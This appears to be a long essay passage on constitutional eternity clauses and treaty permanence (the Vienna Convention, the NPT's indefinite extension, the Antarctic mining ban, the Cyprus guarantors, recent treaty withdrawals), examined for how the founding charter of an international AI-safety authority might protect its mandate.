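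Hein's figures for Europe and post-socialist Central Asia show the same gap. Of the 57 constitutions in force there at the end of 2015, two-thirds gave selected provisions extra protection against amendment at all times, but only one-third contained an unamendable clause. That third excludes Germany's constitution, because Hein thinks Article 146 offers a lawful way around its ban on certain amendments.

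### How they spread

The first modern examples come from the American Revolution. New Jersey's constitution of July 1776 had no amendment procedure, but it made legislators swear never to vote to repeal annual elections, trial by jury or religious freedom. Delaware followed in September with a list of unamendable subjects that included its declaration of rights and its two-chamber legislature.

Maryland's constitution of the same year served a less lofty purpose by requiring a two-thirds vote in both chambers to change anything that particularly concerned the Eastern Shore, which had its own treasurer and six of the fifteen senators. A delegate from the Eastern Shore had proposed the rule, and conservatives from his region and the south controlled the convention. Powerful states negotiating an AI charter could easily ask for similar thresholds to protect their own seats and vetoes alongside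 the duty to prevent catastrophe.

Norway's constitution of 1814 contains the oldest unamendable clause still in force. The clause forbids amendments that contradict the constitution's principles or alter its "spirit", and the constitutional assembly adopted it as its last act. In 1884, after more than a decade of quarrels with monarchists, French republicans passed an ordinary amendment that banned abolishing the republic. The next two French republics copied the ban into their constitutions, and so did the African countries that became independent from France.

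Albania copied it as well, in 1925. Three years later its president, Ahmet Zogu, declared himself king and introduced a new constitution. He kept the unamendable clause but made it protect the monarchy.

The later growth came in two waves. After 1945, ten of the sixteen new German Länder, in both the western and the Soviet zones, adopted unamendable clauses in reaction to the Nazi dictatorship. After 1989, eleven post-socialist countries adopted them, from Romania in 1991 to Kosovo in 2008.

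In Europe, unamendable clauses most often protect the republican form of government, as they did in 22 constitutions between 1798 and 2015. They also commonly protect basic rights, democracy and the independence of the courts. Founders have given nearly everything else some kind of special protection at least once, including the Protestant state church in Iceland. Most of these clauses protect an institution or a right, so there are few close precedents for an AI authority's mandate, which is a duty to prevent something from happening.

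The growth in unamendable clauses since 1945 shows that founders find them attractive, but it is weak evidence that they work, because many countries did not judge their merits independently. A dozen or more former colonies copied the same sentence from the French constitution. The post-socialist countries wrote their constitutions within a few years of one another, often with the same recent history in mind.

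### Twenty-eight annulled amendments

Hein also tried to find out whether courts use the clauses well. Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* examines 153 decisions by European constitutional and supreme courts, from 1945 to 2016, on whether an amendment was itself constitutional. He looked for what distinguishes courts that protect democracy from courts that get in its way, and considered seven factors:

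- whether the constitution had an entrenchment clause;
- what the case was about;
- how democratic the country was in practice;
- how politicised the appointment of judges was;
- how fragmented the party system was;
- what type of procedure brought the case to court;
- whether the country had a socialist past.

The courts usually showed restraint. Hein judges that when they did strike down an amendment, they usually harmed democratic self-government. The level of democracy, the politics of appointing judges and the fragmentation of the party system explain most of the pattern. Entrenchment clauses acted as a "catalyst" because, in most cases, they made it possible for claimants to challenge the amendment and for judges to review it.

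Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* covers 114 decisions from the same period. Courts cited an entrenchment clause to annul an amendment in 28 of them, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990. Hein thinks only about a third of these rulings helped protect anything essential, such as human rights or the rule of law. He concludes that the clauses are not an effective defense against people who would use democratic means to abolish democracy.

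A third of 28 is nine or ten rulings over seven decades, so reclassifying three or four of them would change the proportion noticeably. The classification also takes political judgement, and reasonable people could count the Czech court's 2009 ruling against an early election as either protective or harmful. The seven factors are also hard to separate statistically with so few annulments, particularly since young party systems and politicised courts often occur in the same countries.

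Taken at face value, Hein's figures mean that judges who used these clauses blocked about two legitimate amendments for every harmful one. That does more harm than good if blocking a legitimate amendment is as bad as allowing a harmful one. For an AI authority, allowing a harmful amendment might be worse, because repealing a sound mandate might lead to something irreversible, whereas members whose sensible amendment failed could redraft it and try again. But a tribunal that wrongly kept an obsolete inspection method in place could also cause a catastrophe, so this difference favours strict review only if the permanent clause is narrow enough to exclude such methods.

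### How long constitutions last

An unamendable clause has no legal force once a new constitution replaces the one that contains it, and most constitutions don't last long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, found a mean lifespan of 17 years since 1789. Their book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* reports that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. The second figure may be higher because averages understate how long constitutions will last when many are still in force. Elkins and Ginsburg have since extended the underlying chronology through 2025 in the Comparative Constitutions Project's *CCP Data*.

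If half of all constitutions end within nineteen years, and the rate is steady, about 3.6% end each year and roughly one in forty reaches 100. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), a news report on a paper by Ginsburg and Melton, gives the actual count as 14 of about 900, though most of the 900 were written too recently to have reached that age. If the founders of an AI authority want its mandate to last a century, its charter would need to last far longer than a typical national constitution.

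Wars and other crises explain much of this, as do ambitious leaders who want different rules. But how founders write a constitution also seems to matter. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* finds that constitutions tend to last longer if many groups take part in adopting them, if the text is specific, and if it is fairly easy to amend. The idea is that people who can't renegotiate a constitution as circumstances change will eventually replace it.

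The United States Constitution is the obvious counterexample. A small group of men wrote it, it has little detail, and it is very hard to amend, yet it is the oldest national constitution in force. Elkins and his colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite cigarettes, chocolate and wine. One exception doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but it shows that a rigid text can last under the right conditions.

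Ginsburg and Melton consider Norway the better model. A proposed amendment there cannot go to a vote until after the next general election, but they think the procedure is flexible enough to have kept the 1814 constitution usable. The Local notes that they published through an International IDEA programme that Norway's foreign ministry funds entirely. Norway's constitution also has an unamendable clause, so it has combined flexibility with a nominally permanent core for two centuries.

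Survival is an imperfect measure of a constitution's success, because amendments can replace what the constitution was written to protect. Hungary's communist constitution dated from 1949. In 1989 legislators amended it into the constitution of a multi-party democracy, and it stayed in force until the end of 2011. Counted as a single constitution, it lasted 62 years, though hardly anything its drafters cared about lasted that long. An easily amended charter might likewise let an AI authority survive long after it had lost its original purpose.

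The research on lifespans therefore gives better guidance about the rest of the charter than about the permanent clause. If the members can't update computing thresholds or inspection methods, they have a reason to write a new treaty, and the permanent mandate would disappear along with the old one. But a clause can outlive its constitution if politicians put it into the next one, as they have done twice with the French ban on restoring the monarchy.

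### Rules and habits of amendment

Donald Lutz, a pioneer of research on constitutional amendment, found that stricter amendment procedures produce fewer amendments and that longer constitutions get amended more often. Other scholars have since disputed how consistent the relationship between procedure and amendment frequency is, as Garoupa and Botelho (2021) recount in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*.

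In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton argue that a country's "amendment culture", meaning its people's shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than the formal amendment rule does. They can't observe those attitudes directly across many countries, so they estimate them from the rate at which each country amended its previous constitution.

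The American figure reflects an old amendment rule at least as much as anyone's attitudes, which is the problem with this measure. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that nobody ever amended the country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which this measure counts as a sign of an extremely stagnant culture. But amending the Articles required the consent of all thirteen states. Americans tried to amend them, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a proposed tax on imports. A few years later, delegates got around the unanimity rule by writing a new constitution that needed the approval of only nine states. An AI charter that only a unanimous vote could change might lead people to replace it in the same way.

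The political scientist George Tsebelis argues that amendment rules do matter. He ranks 94 democracies by which actors must agree to an amendment and how large a majority each needs. Important amendments are rare under strict rules, but under loose rules they may be frequent or rare, depending on whether anybody wants them. This would explain why simple averages can make the rules look unimportant. His chapter *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* adds that change is easier when the actors have similar preferences. Under the same two-thirds rule, an AI authority whose leading members trusted one another could revise its policies easily, while one split between rival blocs might be unable to revise anything.

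*Social Capital Institutional Rules and Constitutional Amendment Rates* takes a position between the two. Using data from democracies around the world and from American states, it finds that rigid rules reduce the number of amendments, but that political trust, civic activism and group membership can offset this effect. A new international authority would have little of any of these, and no previous charter from which to infer its amendment culture, so its written rules might matter more than they do in an old democracy.

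All of these studies depend on scoring amendment rules, which is hard. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, another chapter by Tsebelis, describes an Israeli basic law on Jerusalem. Changing its ban on transferring authority over the city takes 80 of the 120 votes in parliament, but changing the article that requires the 80 votes takes only 61. A researcher could reasonably score that rule as either 80 or 61. In Belgium, an amendment normally needs a vote, an election and then a second vote, but the parliament elected in 2010 added a temporary provision that let it make a long list of changes without the intervening election.

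### Permanent cores and difficult procedures

A founder might hope to combine a permanent core with an easy procedure for amending everything else. If countries generally combined the two, those with unamendable subjects would tend to have simpler amendment procedures. Garoupa and Botelho tested this in 37 countries, the 28 members of the European Union at the time and nine others nearby. They asked eight yes-or-no questions about each country's procedure, such as whether an amendment requires a referendum or a supermajority, and eight more about limits on content, such as whether the constitution protects the form of government or individual rights. They then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that summarises many related variables in one score, to score each country on procedure and on content.

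They found no clear trade-off between difficult amendment procedures and strong limits on content. Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Portugal and Romania scored high on both, while Croatia, Iceland, Ireland, Slovenia and Sweden were among those that scored low on both. The United Kingdom had the combination that an AI authority might want, a simple procedure with strong limits on content. But its limits come from common-law principles, since it has no written constitution that could contain an unamendable clause.

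Some of the scores are hard to believe. Denmark has the lowest score for procedural difficulty, but its parliament has to pass an amendment both before and after a general election, and the amendment then has to win a referendum with the support of at least 40% of the electorate. Danes last amended their constitution in 1953. Hungary is rated as having a difficult procedure, although the governing alliance had enough votes in 2011 to replace the constitution by itself. Norway's vague sentence about the constitution's "spirit" scores as high for content as Germany's much more precise clause.

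Garoupa and Botelho report that different measures of amendment difficulty agree less than expected, and suspect that scholars have been measuring different things under the same name. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a constitution can't have both a permanent core and an easy amendment procedure. It does suggest that a permanent core doesn't make the rest of a constitution easier to amend, so founders who want both will have to provide for both deliberately.

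### What the comparisons leave out

Suteu observes that unamendable clauses especially appeal to countries emerging from conflict or dictatorship. These countries are also at greater risk of a coup, whether or not they adopt such a clause. Researchers who compare them with other countries can adjust for wealth or past wars, but they can't easily adjust for how frightened the founders were.

Age creates another distortion. Constitutions more than a century old date from a period when only about one in six had an unamendable clause, so a list of the longest-lasting constitutions will mostly contain ones without such a clause, whether or not the clauses help constitutions last. Most constitutions with one are too young for anyone to know how long they will last.

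Changes that a clause deters cannot be counted, because nobody attempts them. Temporary clauses partly solve this problem because, unlike permanent ones, they expire, and researchers can see what happens next. The United States Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808. In March 1807, Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. This is good evidence that the clause had been holding back a law that a majority wanted.

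A comparison within one constitution avoids some of these problems. Researchers could check whether protected provisions last longer than similar unprotected ones, since both face the same wars, parties and judges. Portugal's list of protected provisions comes close to allowing this. But founders usually protect what they agree on most strongly, and those provisions would probably have lasted longer anyway. The ideal comparison would be with a provision that narrowly missed being protected, but one is seldom identifiable from drafting records.

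### Experiments

An experiment could avoid the selection problem by assigning rules at random. The literature on unamendable clauses does not seem to cite any survey or laboratory experiment that tests one, so the nearest evidence concerns attitudes to constitutions in general.

Dawes and Zink (2022), in *Is "Constitutional Veneration" an Obstacle to Constitutional Amendment?*, tested whether respect for the United States Constitution makes people reluctant to change it. In their first experiment, they asked 822 American adults about two hypothetical proposals, one to strengthen collective bargaining rights and one to require a legislative supermajority for tax increases. They conclude that veneration can be a psychological obstacle to amendment. This gives some support to the idea that a founding text can gain protection beyond its formal rules. However, Americans have had more than two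 centuries to develop that respect, and nobody would feel it for a new AI charter.

In another American survey experiment, researchers described a state supreme court striking down a policy and varied the year voters had adopted the constitutional provision behind the ruling. Respondents supported the court more when the provision dated from the twenty-first century than from the nineteenth, even if they liked the policy. If people react to treaties the same way, a tribunal would find it harder to win public support for enforcing an AI mandate as the mandate aged.

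A Japanese experiment tested whether support for an amendment depends on who proposes it. Respondents judged twelve hypothetical amendments, which the researchers attributed either to the governing party or to a neutral panel of constitutional experts. Support for many of them was three to nine percentage points higher when they were attributed to the experts. A proposal to repeal an AI mandate might likewise be most persuasive coming from scientists who said, perhaps correctly, that the danger had passed.

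## Permanence in treaties and the charters of international bodies

A permanent clause in a national constitution limits a legislature, but an AI authority's charter would be a treaty. A treaty gets its force from the consent of the states that join it, and those states can agree to undo it.

### What all the parties can do together

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a United Nations treaty with 119 parties, contains most of the rules on changing and ending treaties. The United States and France have not joined it, but courts and governments treat most of its rules as customary law that applies to all states.

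Article 39 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, and Article 54 lets them end it "at any time by consent of all the parties". Neither makes an exception for a treaty that forbids its own amendment. In its 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the basis for the Convention, the UN's International Law Commission explained that all the parties can always agree to end a treaty, whatever it provides about its own termination, and that they don't need another treaty to do so. The Commission considered requiring, for some years after a treaty's adoption, the consent of two-thirds of all the states that had adopted the text, including those that had not yet joined, but dropped the idea as an unnecessary complication.

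If a hundred states adopt an AI charter that allows most amendments by a two-thirds vote but forbids any change to the mandate, they can still lawfully repeal the mandate, but only if all hundred agree.

Ninety-nine of the hundred members might still try to drop the mandate among themselves. Article 41 allows some parties to change a treaty among themselves if the treaty doesn't prohibit the change, the other parties' rights stay intact, and the change doesn't defeat the treaty's purpose. A pact to abandon the mandate wouldn't meet these conditions and would breach the treaty, but the remaining member would have to complain to the same governments that no longer wanted inspectors.

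By default, an amendment to a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Large organisations usually let a majority amend the charter for all members. An unamendable clause in such a charter therefore has a fairly modest effect, since it removes one subject from the majority's power and restores the requirement that all members agree.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains one protection against unanimous repeal. Under Article 37, if a treaty gives a right to a state that isn't a party, and the parties meant the right to be irrevocable, they can't revoke it without that state's consent. Founders of an AI authority could try to use this rule by giving a few outside states a right to have the mandate continue. Ending the mandate would then require those states' consent, although a small country with such a veto would come under heavy pressure to give it up.

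### Leaving a treaty

An unamendable clause doesn't stop a party from leaving the treaty. If a treaty has no rule on withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to leave only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. The International Law Commission thought that some treaties, such as those fixing a border, plainly rule out unilateral exit. A treaty to prevent extinction would lose much of its value if one party could leave to build the forbidden system, but a court could not assume that its grave purpose implies a ban on leaving. The Genocide Convention and the 1949 Geneva Conventions also have grave purposes, and they expressly allow withdrawal.

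A treaty can be harder to leave if it has no exit clause. In 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed, and in 2000 North Korea submitted its next report under the Covenant. Remaining a party did little for the civil rights of North Koreans.

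A government might also argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. The International Court of Justice has interpreted these conditions strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's claim that political upheaval and new environmental knowledge had released it from a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. States that sign an AI charter would know that the technology was changing fast, so they could hardly claim that they had not foreseen further change. They might have a better case if advanced AI were proven dependably safe, though a founder could reply that the charter existed to find out whether it was.

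Breach is a bigger threat to a permanent mandate than changed circumstances. Normally, a state that suffers from another's breach may suspend the treaty only towards the offender. The International Law Commission saw that this would not work for disarmament, because a country can't rearm against one neighbour while staying disarmed towards the rest. Article 60 therefore lets any other party suspend its own obligations towards every party if one party's serious breach of such a treaty radically changes everyone's position. If one major power secretly trained a forbidden model, every other member of an AI authority could probably suspend its obligations without leaving the organisation or amending the charter. The drafters can replace this rule with the charter's own provisions on breach, and would be wise to do so.

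### Could a ban on AI catastrophe become a peremptory norm?

A few rules of international law bind states even if they all agree to set them aside. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls these peremptory norms and defines them as norms that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. The usual examples are the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggressive war. Only a later peremptory norm can change an existing one. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded, and under Article 64 a new peremptory norm ends any existing treaty that conflicts with it.

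Founders can't create a peremptory norm by calling it one in a charter, because that status depends on whether states generally accept it. In 2022 the International Law Commission concluded that acceptance by a very large and representative majority is enough, so one hostile government could not block it. A country that deliberately used AI to exterminate people would violate existing peremptory norms. The harder case is a developer who recklessly builds something that nobody can control. States would first have to agree on which conduct is too dangerous, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that this could take a very long time. In 1996, more than fifty years after Hiroshima, the ICJ could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake.

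Even an established peremptory norm against causing a catastrophe would give the authority limited protection. It would void a treaty that allowed members to cause one, but probably not a treaty that only closed the authority, because dismissing the inspectors is not itself a catastrophe. Similarly, the ban on torture is peremptory, but a state can lawfully leave the Convention against Torture and escape its reporting duties. A peremptory norm would still be valuable because it could outlast the charter, but it would not provide a budget or staff.

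### The UN Charter and its five vetoes

The UN Charter has no unamendable clause, but any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block a change to any part of it. Article 108 requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, to ratify it (United Nations, 1966). The amendment then binds every member, including those that opposed it.

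Article 109 of the UN Charter provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. Some delegates at San Francisco in 1945 disliked the great powers' veto and wanted a compulsory revision later. They obtained only a rule that put the question of holding a conference on the General Assembly's agenda after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one at an "appropriate time", but it has never taken place. Each of the five permanent members could still veto any changes a conference recommended.

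The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists every change members have made to the UN Charter. They enlarged the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27 and later to 54, and adjusted the voting rules to fit. They have never amended the UN's purposes or removed any permanent member's veto.

The Security Council's enlargement shows that states with a veto over an amendment may let it pass even if they did not vote for it. In the Assembly vote of December 1963, France and the Soviet Union opposed the change, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified it within two years. Many of the countries asking for more seats were newly independent, and neither side in the Cold War wanted to offend them.

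If the leading AI powers had similar vetoes, an AI authority's mandate would be nearly permanent without any special clause. But its computing thresholds and inspection methods would also be nearly permanent, unless the charter let members change them by an easier procedure.

### A treaty that became permanent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the closest precedent for a permanent duty to prevent catastrophe, though states made it permanent only later. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, five nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament and the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The negotiators could not agree to make the treaty permanent immediately. They agreed instead that a conference would decide after 25 years whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods (Selezneva 2025, *Russian-American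 Cooperation on NPT Extension*).

At the 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Canada proposed indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Indonesia and ten other states submitted a rival proposal, and Mexico submitted a third. A simple majority could have decided the matter, but the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains that the parties wanted consensus on such an important decision if possible. According to the Acronym Institute, the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, achieved this by getting everyone to agree that a majority supported indefinite extension. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, in a package with decisions on disarmament goals and stronger reviews.

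Malaysia's delegate objected that the treaty's indefinite extension did not reflect a consensus, and that a secret ballot would have turned out differently. He called it a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers, who would no longer have to earn the treaty's renewal. Malaysia and others had wanted rolling 25-year extensions, which he thought would have been permanent in effect while giving members a legal basis for reviewing compliance. China welcomed the indefinite extension but insisted that it did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons forever.

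Malaysia's prediction was only partly right. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 40,000 warheads in 1995 to roughly 12,000, mostly because of decisions in Washington and Moscow that had little to do with the treaty's duration. But the nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. An AI charter might contain a similar bargain, in which countries without advanced AI accept limits in return for a share of its benefits. Those countries could reasonably ask what leverage they would keep once the limits were permanent.

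Roznai's theory casts doubt on permanent clauses that members add by amendment. The NPT avoids this problem because its original text authorised members to decide, after a trial period, whether to make the treaty permanent. Founders of an AI authority who are unsure of their wording could likewise provide for a decision on permanence after ten or twenty years, but they would risk support for the mandate fading by then.

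Members can still leave a treaty that has no expiry date. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the treaty, but North Korea did not return or give up its weapons. The other parties have never formally decided whether it is still a member. One summary of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) counts 188 parties, excluding North Korea.

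Iran may be the next country to leave the treaty. After American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, lawmakers proposed withdrawing, and the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes one as saying that membership had "brought us no benefit". Antena 3's *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea de noi arme nucleare* (2026) reports that parliament was studying the international consequences before voting. The bills were registered in late November 2026, and a lawmaker cited by the Russian magazine Profile (2026) said deputies were willing to pass them. Iran's case differs from North Korea's because its lawmakers say that they don't want a bomb and that the treaty failed to protect them. Members of an AI authority would have a similar grievance if they accepted inspections and a rival attacked their data centres anyway.

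### The IAEA's statute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify compliance with the NPT, has an easier amendment rule than the UN. An amendment to its 1956 Statute binds every member once two-thirds have ratified it. No member has a veto, but one that can't accept an amendment may leave. Three amendments have taken effect, all concerning the make-up of the agency's governing board. In 1999 the members approved two more, one to enlarge the board again and one to allow two-year budgets, but more than 25 years later neither has enough ratifications to take effect.

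The IAEA's work has changed far more than its Statute. The Statute, written more than a decade before the NPT, let the agency apply safeguards whenever the parties to another agreement asked it to. The NPT could then require its non-nuclear members to accept inspections of all their nuclear material without an amendment to the Statute. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the board approved a model protocol in 1997 that gives them wider access, which didn't require an amendment either.

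An AI authority could keep its mandate in a charter that rarely changes and put its inspection methods in separate agreements, but each country would have to accept each new agreement. Iran, for example, signed the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1997 Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2006 and again in 2021.

### Mining in Antarctica

The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans all mining on the continent except for scientific research. The ban becomes easier to change in 2048 but, contrary to common belief, does not expire then.

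Until 2048, changing the ban on Antarctic mining requires the agreement of all the consultative parties, the states with a vote in Antarctic decisions. From 2048, any of them can call a review conference, which can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties if that majority includes three-quarters of the states that had a vote in 1991. Three-quarters of the current voting states must then ratify the amendment, including every state that had a vote in 1991. The ban also stays in place until a binding system for regulating mining is in force.

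The United States would not accept the protocol without a right to withdraw. If an amendment does not take effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice and leave two years later. A country that wanted to mine would therefore have to wait until 2048, persuade a review conference to adopt an amendment, wait three years without the amendment taking effect, give notice, and wait two more years.

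Nobody has mined Antarctica commercially, and no government has formally proposed lifting the ban. This is only weak evidence that the procedure works, because digging through kilometres of ice would be very expensive and the same minerals are available elsewhere. An AI mandate, by contrast, would forbid things that companies badly want to do now. Still, requiring a replacement to be in force before a protection can be repealed is a good idea, and national eternity clauses have no such requirement. It would let members of an AI authority replace an obsolete safeguard while making it much harder to abolish one out of impatience.

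### Cyprus and its guarantors

Cyprus tried to solve the enforcement problem by involving other countries. Its constitution at independence from Britain in 1960 divided power between the Greek Cypriot majority and the Turkish Cypriot minority. The president had to be Greek Cypriot and the vice-president Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto certain decisions. Article 182 made a long list of "basic articles" unamendable. In a separate treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the state of affairs that those articles established. Each reserved the right to act alone to restore that state of affairs if the three could not agree on joint action.

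The two communities soon disagreed about taxes, the army and separate town councils. In November 1963 President Makarios, who said the constitution was unworkable, proposed thirteen amendments, several of which would have changed basic articles. Turkey rejected them. Fighting broke out in December, and Turkish Cypriots left the government or, in their account, were driven out. In 1964 the remaining authorities merged the country's two highest courts, although the basic articles provided for both. The new Supreme Court upheld the merger on grounds of necessity, because the old courts could no longer function.

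In July 1974 Greece's military rulers backed a coup against President Makarios of Cyprus. Turkey invaded five days later, citing its right as a guarantor, and occupied the north. It did not restore the 1960 constitution, and the island is still divided.

Many of Cyprus's problems, including nationalist militias and meddling by Greece and Turkey, had nothing to do with Article 182, but the case is still a serious warning about outside guarantors. All three guarantors had interests of their own. Greece helped to overthrow the government whose constitution it had guaranteed, and Turkey used the guarantee to justify an occupation. An AI charter that authorised any major power to act alone whenever it thought the mandate was in danger could give that power a legal excuse to bomb a rival's data centre.

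### Whether EU treaty revision has limits

Unlike most international bodies, the European Union has a court whose rulings governments usually obey. The EU's treaties contain no unamendable clause. Under the main revision procedure, all member states must agree on an amendment and then ratify it. The 2007 Lisbon Treaty added simpler procedures for some changes, but these still require governments to agree unanimously.

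Some lawyers think that the EU treaties have an unwritten core that cannot be amended. Their main evidence is a 1991 opinion in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected the court planned under an agreement for a wider European economic area, because it conflicted with the foundations of the Community. The judges added that amending the treaty article on such agreements would not solve the problem. This may imply that no amendment could override those foundations, but the remark concerned one article, and the judges did not discuss what the member states could do by rewriting the treaties as a whole. The question was not tested, because the negotiators changed the planned court.

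Others reply that the member states, which German judges have called the "masters of the treaties", can change anything if they all agree. The Vienna Convention supports this view. The Court of Justice has reviewed an amendment once, in 2012, when an Irish member of parliament argued that governments had used a simplified procedure for a change that needed the full one. The Court upheld the amendment, and only considered whether governments had respected the limits of the simplified procedure.

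When governments cannot agree unanimously, they find other routes. In December 2011 Britain blocked a treaty change on budget discipline, and three months later 25 of the 27 EU members signed a separate treaty with much the same content. National courts have not been much of an obstacle either. *Ever Closer Remoteness of the Peoples of Europe?* (2016) argues that when their countries ratified European treaties, German judges did not satisfactorily enforce their constitution's written limits on amendment, and French and Irish judges denied that any essential limits existed.

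### Changing a mandate without amending it

International bodies also have implied powers, which their charters don't list but which they need to do their jobs. Two ICJ opinions show how differently judges can approach these powers.

The *Certain Expenses* opinion of 1962 concerned the cost of UN troops in Egypt and the Congo. The Charter doesn't mention peacekeeping. France refused to pay for the force in the Congo, and the Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, arguing that the Assembly had no authority over such matters. The Court held by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which the Assembly could divide among the members. The judges reasoned that when the UN acts in a way that suits one of its stated purposes, it should be presumed to have the power to do so. They also accepted that each UN body must judge the limits of its own authority, at least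 in the first instance.

The Court was much stricter in 1996, when the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal, given their effects on health and the environment. By eleven votes to three, the judges refused to answer. They accepted that the WHO could prepare for the medical consequences of a nuclear war, but pointed out that those consequences are the same whether or not using the weapons is legal. A specialised agency has only the powers that its particular purpose requires, and states had assigned disarmament to other parts of the UN.

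The two opinions probably differ because the UN has a very broad purpose, to maintain peace and security, while the WHO is a specialist body. An AI authority would be a specialist body with a purpose nearly as broad as the UN's, so either opinion could serve as a precedent. If its members voted to abolish inspections of small laboratories, a tribunal following the 1962 approach might hold that the authority can still inspect them, because its permanent duty to prevent catastrophe implies the power. This would weaken the members' right to revise the authority's powers. Under the 1996 approach, the authority might have no say over military AI, because other bodies deal with weapons.

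Members can also change a text's effect by behaving differently. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important decisions, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour. Since the 1940s, however, the Security Council has let such decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, and the ICJ accepted this practice in 1971. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of later practice that shows the parties' agreement about what a treaty means. The Commission's draft would also have let practice modify a treaty, but governments removed that article at the Vienna conference, evidently because they saw the danger. Still, the line between a new interpretation and a modification is hard to draw.

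If members of an AI authority ignored small violations for ten years, a government could argue that the members had agreed on a narrower meaning of "catastrophe". Formal protests from even a few members would weaken that argument, since the members' practice has to show agreement among the parties.

### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Recent events suggest that withdrawal is a more immediate threat to an international mandate than amendment. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them, including the UN climate convention, the Venice Commission (which advises governments on constitutional reform) and the International Law Commission. In *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*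 (2026), the White House said the bodies no longer serve American interests.

For the 31 UN bodies on the list, leaving means ending participation and funding as far as the law permits. Many are offices or committees with no separate membership to give up. Others have formal exit procedures, and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) points out that the United States would still have to follow them.

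In January 2025, the United States gave notice that it would leave the WHO and the Paris climate agreement. According to *International Withdrawal*, from the legal information site Terms.Law, both required a year's notice, and the departure from Paris took effect on 27 January 2026. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on condition that the country paid what it owed for the year. The United States left in January 2026 with dues outstanding, and nobody could force it to stay until it paid.

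Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and all five were out by February 2026. The treaty is of "unlimited duration" but lets members leave on six months' notice, unless they are at war when the notice expires. The five are stable democracies that usually keep their promises, and they had supported the ban for years. They left because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined the treaty. Members of a global AI authority could easily reason the same way if a rival outside it seemed to be gaining a lead in AI.

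Governments can also use other countries' withdrawals to justify their own. The Tehran Times reports that an Iranian lawmaker mentioned the American withdrawals and asked why the West should object if Iran left the NPT.

Most members of these organisations have stayed, and the WHO and the mine ban both continue without the states that left. An AI authority might be less resilient. The WHO can vaccinate children in Kenya without American help, but an agreement not to build a dangerous system could fail if one capable country is outside it. A withdrawal notice period of six or twelve months may also be long enough for a government to train the forbidden model before the other members have agreed on a response.

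### Courts and founders between states

Member governments hold constituent power over a treaty when they all agree, so amending the charter differs from founding it again only in the number of votes needed. Each government can also leave, after which the charter no longer binds it. A permanent clause in a treaty is therefore weaker than one in a constitution. A treaty's members also have a lawful way to correct a bad mandate, which Suteu found missing in many countries.

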